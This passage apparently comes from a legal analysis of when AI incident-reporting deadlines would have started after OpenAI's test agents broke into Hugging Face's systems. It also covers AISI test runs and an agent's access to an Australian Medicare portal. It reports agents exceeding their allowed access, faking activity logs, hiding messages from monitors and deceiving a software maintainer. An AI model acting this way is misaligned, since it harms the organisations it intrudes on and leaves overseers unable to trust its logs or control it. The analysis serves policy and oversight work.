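The two accounts differ by a day on when the companies first made contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on August 5, and dates the customer enquiry to July 16 rather than July 17. Both accounts give July 20 as the day OpenAI made the link.

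### When the deadlines would have started

If the intrusion qualified under each law and OpenAI already knew every other fact the definition required, the deadlines would have been as follows, without adjusting for weekends.

| Rule and reading | Clock starts | Last filing day |
|---|---|---|
| California, facts | July 20 or 21 | August 4 or 5 |
| California, constructive knowledge from inquiry notice | July 17 | August 1 |
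| California, constructive knowledge from when a prompt check would have found the link | About July 18 | About August 2 |
| New York and Illinois, reasonable belief | July 20 | July 23 |
| EU Code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 20 or 21 | July 25 or 26 |

The two possible dates for California and the EU reflect OpenAI's growing certainty. On July 20 it thought a connection was likely, which is enough for a reasonable belief, and by July 21 it was telling the public that it knew there was one. The conclusion reading gives no date, because OpenAI may never have decided that the event met the legal definition. The public statement would not have satisfied any of these duties, because each requires a report to a particular authority.

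Hugging Face's post did not start a deadline by itself. Any frontier developer that read it learned that an intrusion had happened but had no particular reason to think its own model was responsible.

OpenAI had more reason than most companies to check for a link between Hugging Face's post and its own hacking tests. It knew that agents in those tests had taken over an internal service less than two weeks earlier, and that some agents had reached the internet in May. The post described agents that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. A prudent company might have compared the post with what it knew about its own agents. When OpenAI investigated the July 19 alert, it took about a day to find the link, so a check that began on July 17 might have found it by July 18.

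On the other hand, plenty of people use AI agents for hacking, and OpenAI could reasonably have believed that it had fixed the problem when it rebuilt the compromised service with new restrictions on July 6. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That concession would help an argument for constructive knowledge, but it is not an admission that OpenAI had discovered the intrusion earlier.

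OpenAI also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board or what the agents' communication meant. This would probably not postpone a deadline, because responders had identified the message board on June 27, and under the usual rule of imputation their knowledge counts as the company's. OpenAI now plans to set severity levels at which staff must escalate this kind of behaviour, which should help such facts reach the people who decide whether to file.

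### Whether the intrusion qualified in California

Legislators questioned officials about frontier AI and cybersecurity at a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on August 10, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Pho reports in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

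In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither official says which part of the definition wasn't met. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and its outside reviewers published their detailed findings. His office has no express power to define the term, and the Attorney General enforces the law, so a court could disagree with him. Still, a developer that hadn't filed a report could fairly cite the view of the office that receives such reports.

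KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler explanation, that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. It also says the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Both statements overstate the law's limits. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, which requires no harm, and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception.

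Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, examine each element of the definition and reach a more cautious answer. They rule out the three harm categories and leave the deception category open. Their reading of the exclusion is narrower than KQED's and fits the text better. Their main doubt is about catastrophic risk.

They published in July, when outsiders could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. More evidence emerged in August. According to Mission Local, METR, an independent research group that OpenAI invited to review the incident alongside Redwood Research, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deception than openly trying to get round a restriction. The false entries would matter most if OpenAI used those logs to monitor the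 agents and the entries helped them avoid its controls.

OpenAI's own descriptions offer evidence both for and against catastrophic risk. Its technical report calls the capabilities on display "a critical shift in the security landscape", which an attorney general could cite as evidence of such risk. The same report says that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That reduction is reassuring about ChatGPT but does less to rule out catastrophic risk under California law, whose definition also covers a developer's own use of its models.

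The evidence now public makes the case for calling the intrusion a critical safety incident stronger than it was in July. The case isn't clear-cut, because the doubt about catastrophic risk remains.

When the 15 days began also depends on which facts make the event qualify. If it qualified only because of the faked logs, the period could not start until OpenAI knew about them. If OpenAI had first learned of them when METR and Redwood published their review on August 26, outside research would have started the period, and the deadline would have been September 10. But OpenAI says the review informed its own analysis, so it had probably seen some of the findings before publication.

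The discovery date could also be earlier than July 20. The deception category concerns OpenAI's controls, so OpenAI could have discovered an incident of this kind without knowing about Hugging Face. If the July 19 alert led OpenAI to enough facts, the report was due on August 3. If the July 5 compromise was itself a qualifying incident, which is harder to argue, the report was due on July 20, the same day OpenAI learned whose systems its agents had entered.

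Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That is plausible because the bill defined an incident more loosely. The bill's deadline would have fallen on about July 23.

### Whether the intrusion qualified in the EU

The harm to Hugging Face does not fit easily into Article 3(49). The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI says the agents did download four private code repositories, but, as with copied weights, it is unclear whether copying code seriously harms property. On July 16 Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data, which would matter for the fundamental-rights category. If the Code's five-day deadline covers serious breaches that cause no further harm, the intrusion is much more likely to count as a reportable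 incident.

It is also uncertain how far the EU rules apply to the main model involved, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The AI Act generally places duties on companies that put models on the EU market. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, as saying that most existing AI regulation does not cover models used inside the companies that build them. OpenAI could not rely entirely on that argument, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released widely on July 9, also took part.

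OpenAI notified the EU authorities, as GovAI reported. The company may have believed it was required to, or it may have filed as a precaution. Outsiders don't have the date of the notice, so they can't compare it with the July deadline.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The closest real case of outside testers informing developers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by agents, across seven models, to solve cybersecurity challenges on two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

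In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI warns against reading much into these rates, since most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent and some of the tasks were misconfigured.

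In the most serious case, an agent deceived the maintainer of a public software project while trying to get malicious code accepted into it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

This was probably not a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, and the agents deceived strangers rather than Anthropic or OpenAI. AISI had turned off the developers' filters, so the agents did not need to defeat them.

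The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't fit either, because no listed harm resulted. But the attempt on the software project could be a near miss. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. If the code would have caused serious damage once accepted, Anthropic should consider the episode when it assesses the risks of Mythos 5 under the Code of Practice.

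#### When the developers learned of the actions

AISI does not say when it told the developers. The unsanctioned activity ran from July 25 to July 28, and AISI detected it on the morning of July 28. Its report was public by August 5, when Willison (2026) quoted the technical version. AISI said in its announcement that it would continue to work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, which suggests that both already knew by then. They therefore probably learned of the actions between July 28 and August 5.

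If the event had qualified, that uncertainty would matter a great deal.

| Rule | Due if the developers knew on July 28 | Due if they first knew on August 5 |
|---|---|---|
| California | August 12 | August 20 |
| New York and Illinois | July 31 | August 8 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | August 2 | August 10 |

The deadline could not start until the developers themselves learned the facts, from AISI or from their own records. AISI knew the facts on July 28, but it tests models as part of the government and is not the developers' agent, so the law would not normally treat its knowledge as theirs.

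Once AISI told them, they would have had little reason to delay. AISI knew which model was involved in every run and had transcripts of the agents' actions. A developer that received that material from a government tester would probably have had a reasonable belief as soon as someone competent read it. Under the approach in EU data-protection guidance, it would have been aware at once. By contrast, OpenAI could not have told from Hugging Face's post that its own model was involved.

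Secondary sources are less reliable for dates. The AI Incident Database lists the incident date as July 26, which is within the period of activity but two days before AISI noticed anything. A deadline counted from that date would be wrong.

Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place. AISI says it also contacted other affected parties. It doesn't mention any regulatory filing by Anthropic or OpenAI. Either company could have filed confidentially or decided it had nothing to file.

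### The Australian Medicare portal

An AI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on September 10.

In the first gap, from June to August, a deadline based on actual knowledge could not have started. OpenAI could have been at fault for those months only under a constructive knowledge standard or a separate duty to monitor.

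The second gap is the time between OpenAI making the discovery and notifying the government. It was at least 10 days if OpenAI made the discovery on August 31, and 40 days if it did so on August 1. These dates do not establish that any of the three kinds of law applied. Access to a portal does not by itself meet the American or the European definition of a reportable incident.

The two laws would treat the same delay differently. Suppose a developer discovered a qualifying incident in August and filed its report on September 10. In California, the report would be on time if the developer discovered the incident on August 26 or later. In New York, it would be late in any case, because even an incident discovered on August 31 would have to be reported by September 3.

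OpenAI's notice to Australia would not have counted as a filing under any of these laws, because it went to a different government. Its timing also does not show when OpenAI might have filed elsewhere. The reporting duties set no general deadline for telling the organisation whose systems an agent entered. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, largely because it needed the victim's help to do so.

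### Connecting an incident to a model

An outside account is most useful for starting a deadline when it identifies the model. Testers such as AISI can easily name the model because they choose which one to run, but victims usually can't. Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but it did not know which model was behind it.

The developer often has the missing evidence. In July, Hugging Face had traces of the attacker, while OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing. If Hugging Face's post had included the name of the OpenAI server, OpenAI could have connected the two as soon as someone there checked the name, perhaps on July 17. Every deadline that depended on that connection would then have come about three days earlier. Hugging Face may not have found the server name by then, and a victim that is still investigating has good reasons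 not to publish such details, but it could send them privately to the company concerned.

A publication about one company's model can also lead another company to find incidents of its own. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked into three other organisations, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. OpenAI's statement did not make Anthropic aware of those three events, so if any had been reportable, Anthropic's deadline would have started when its review found the relevant facts, not on July 21.

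Journalists can also link an incident to a developer. Mission Local notes that in early September Reuters tied OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website, though OpenAI may already have known by then.

### What the public record leaves out

Almost everything known about the timing of the Hugging Face case comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at July 7 to July 13, while Mission Local gives the period as June 26 to July 13. On either account, the period ended before Hugging Face published its post and before OpenAI made the connection, so the reviewers could not test the part of the timeline that matters most here.

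The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. Nobody independent has confirmed the company's dates for events between July 16 and July 21, though its account may be accurate and includes several details that reflect badly on OpenAI.

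Public records won't show whether OpenAI reported the intrusion, because California exempts incident reports from disclosure. Snow's statement that the intrusion fell below the threshold suggests that his office did not consider a report mandatory, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI never sent one. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. That communication could have been anything from a phone call to a formal filing. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

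Even a leaked filing might not show when the developer discovered the incident. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the state reports require little more than the date of the incident and a brief summary. The lawsuit that California's Attorney General filed in November is more likely to bring out the relevant emails and alerts.
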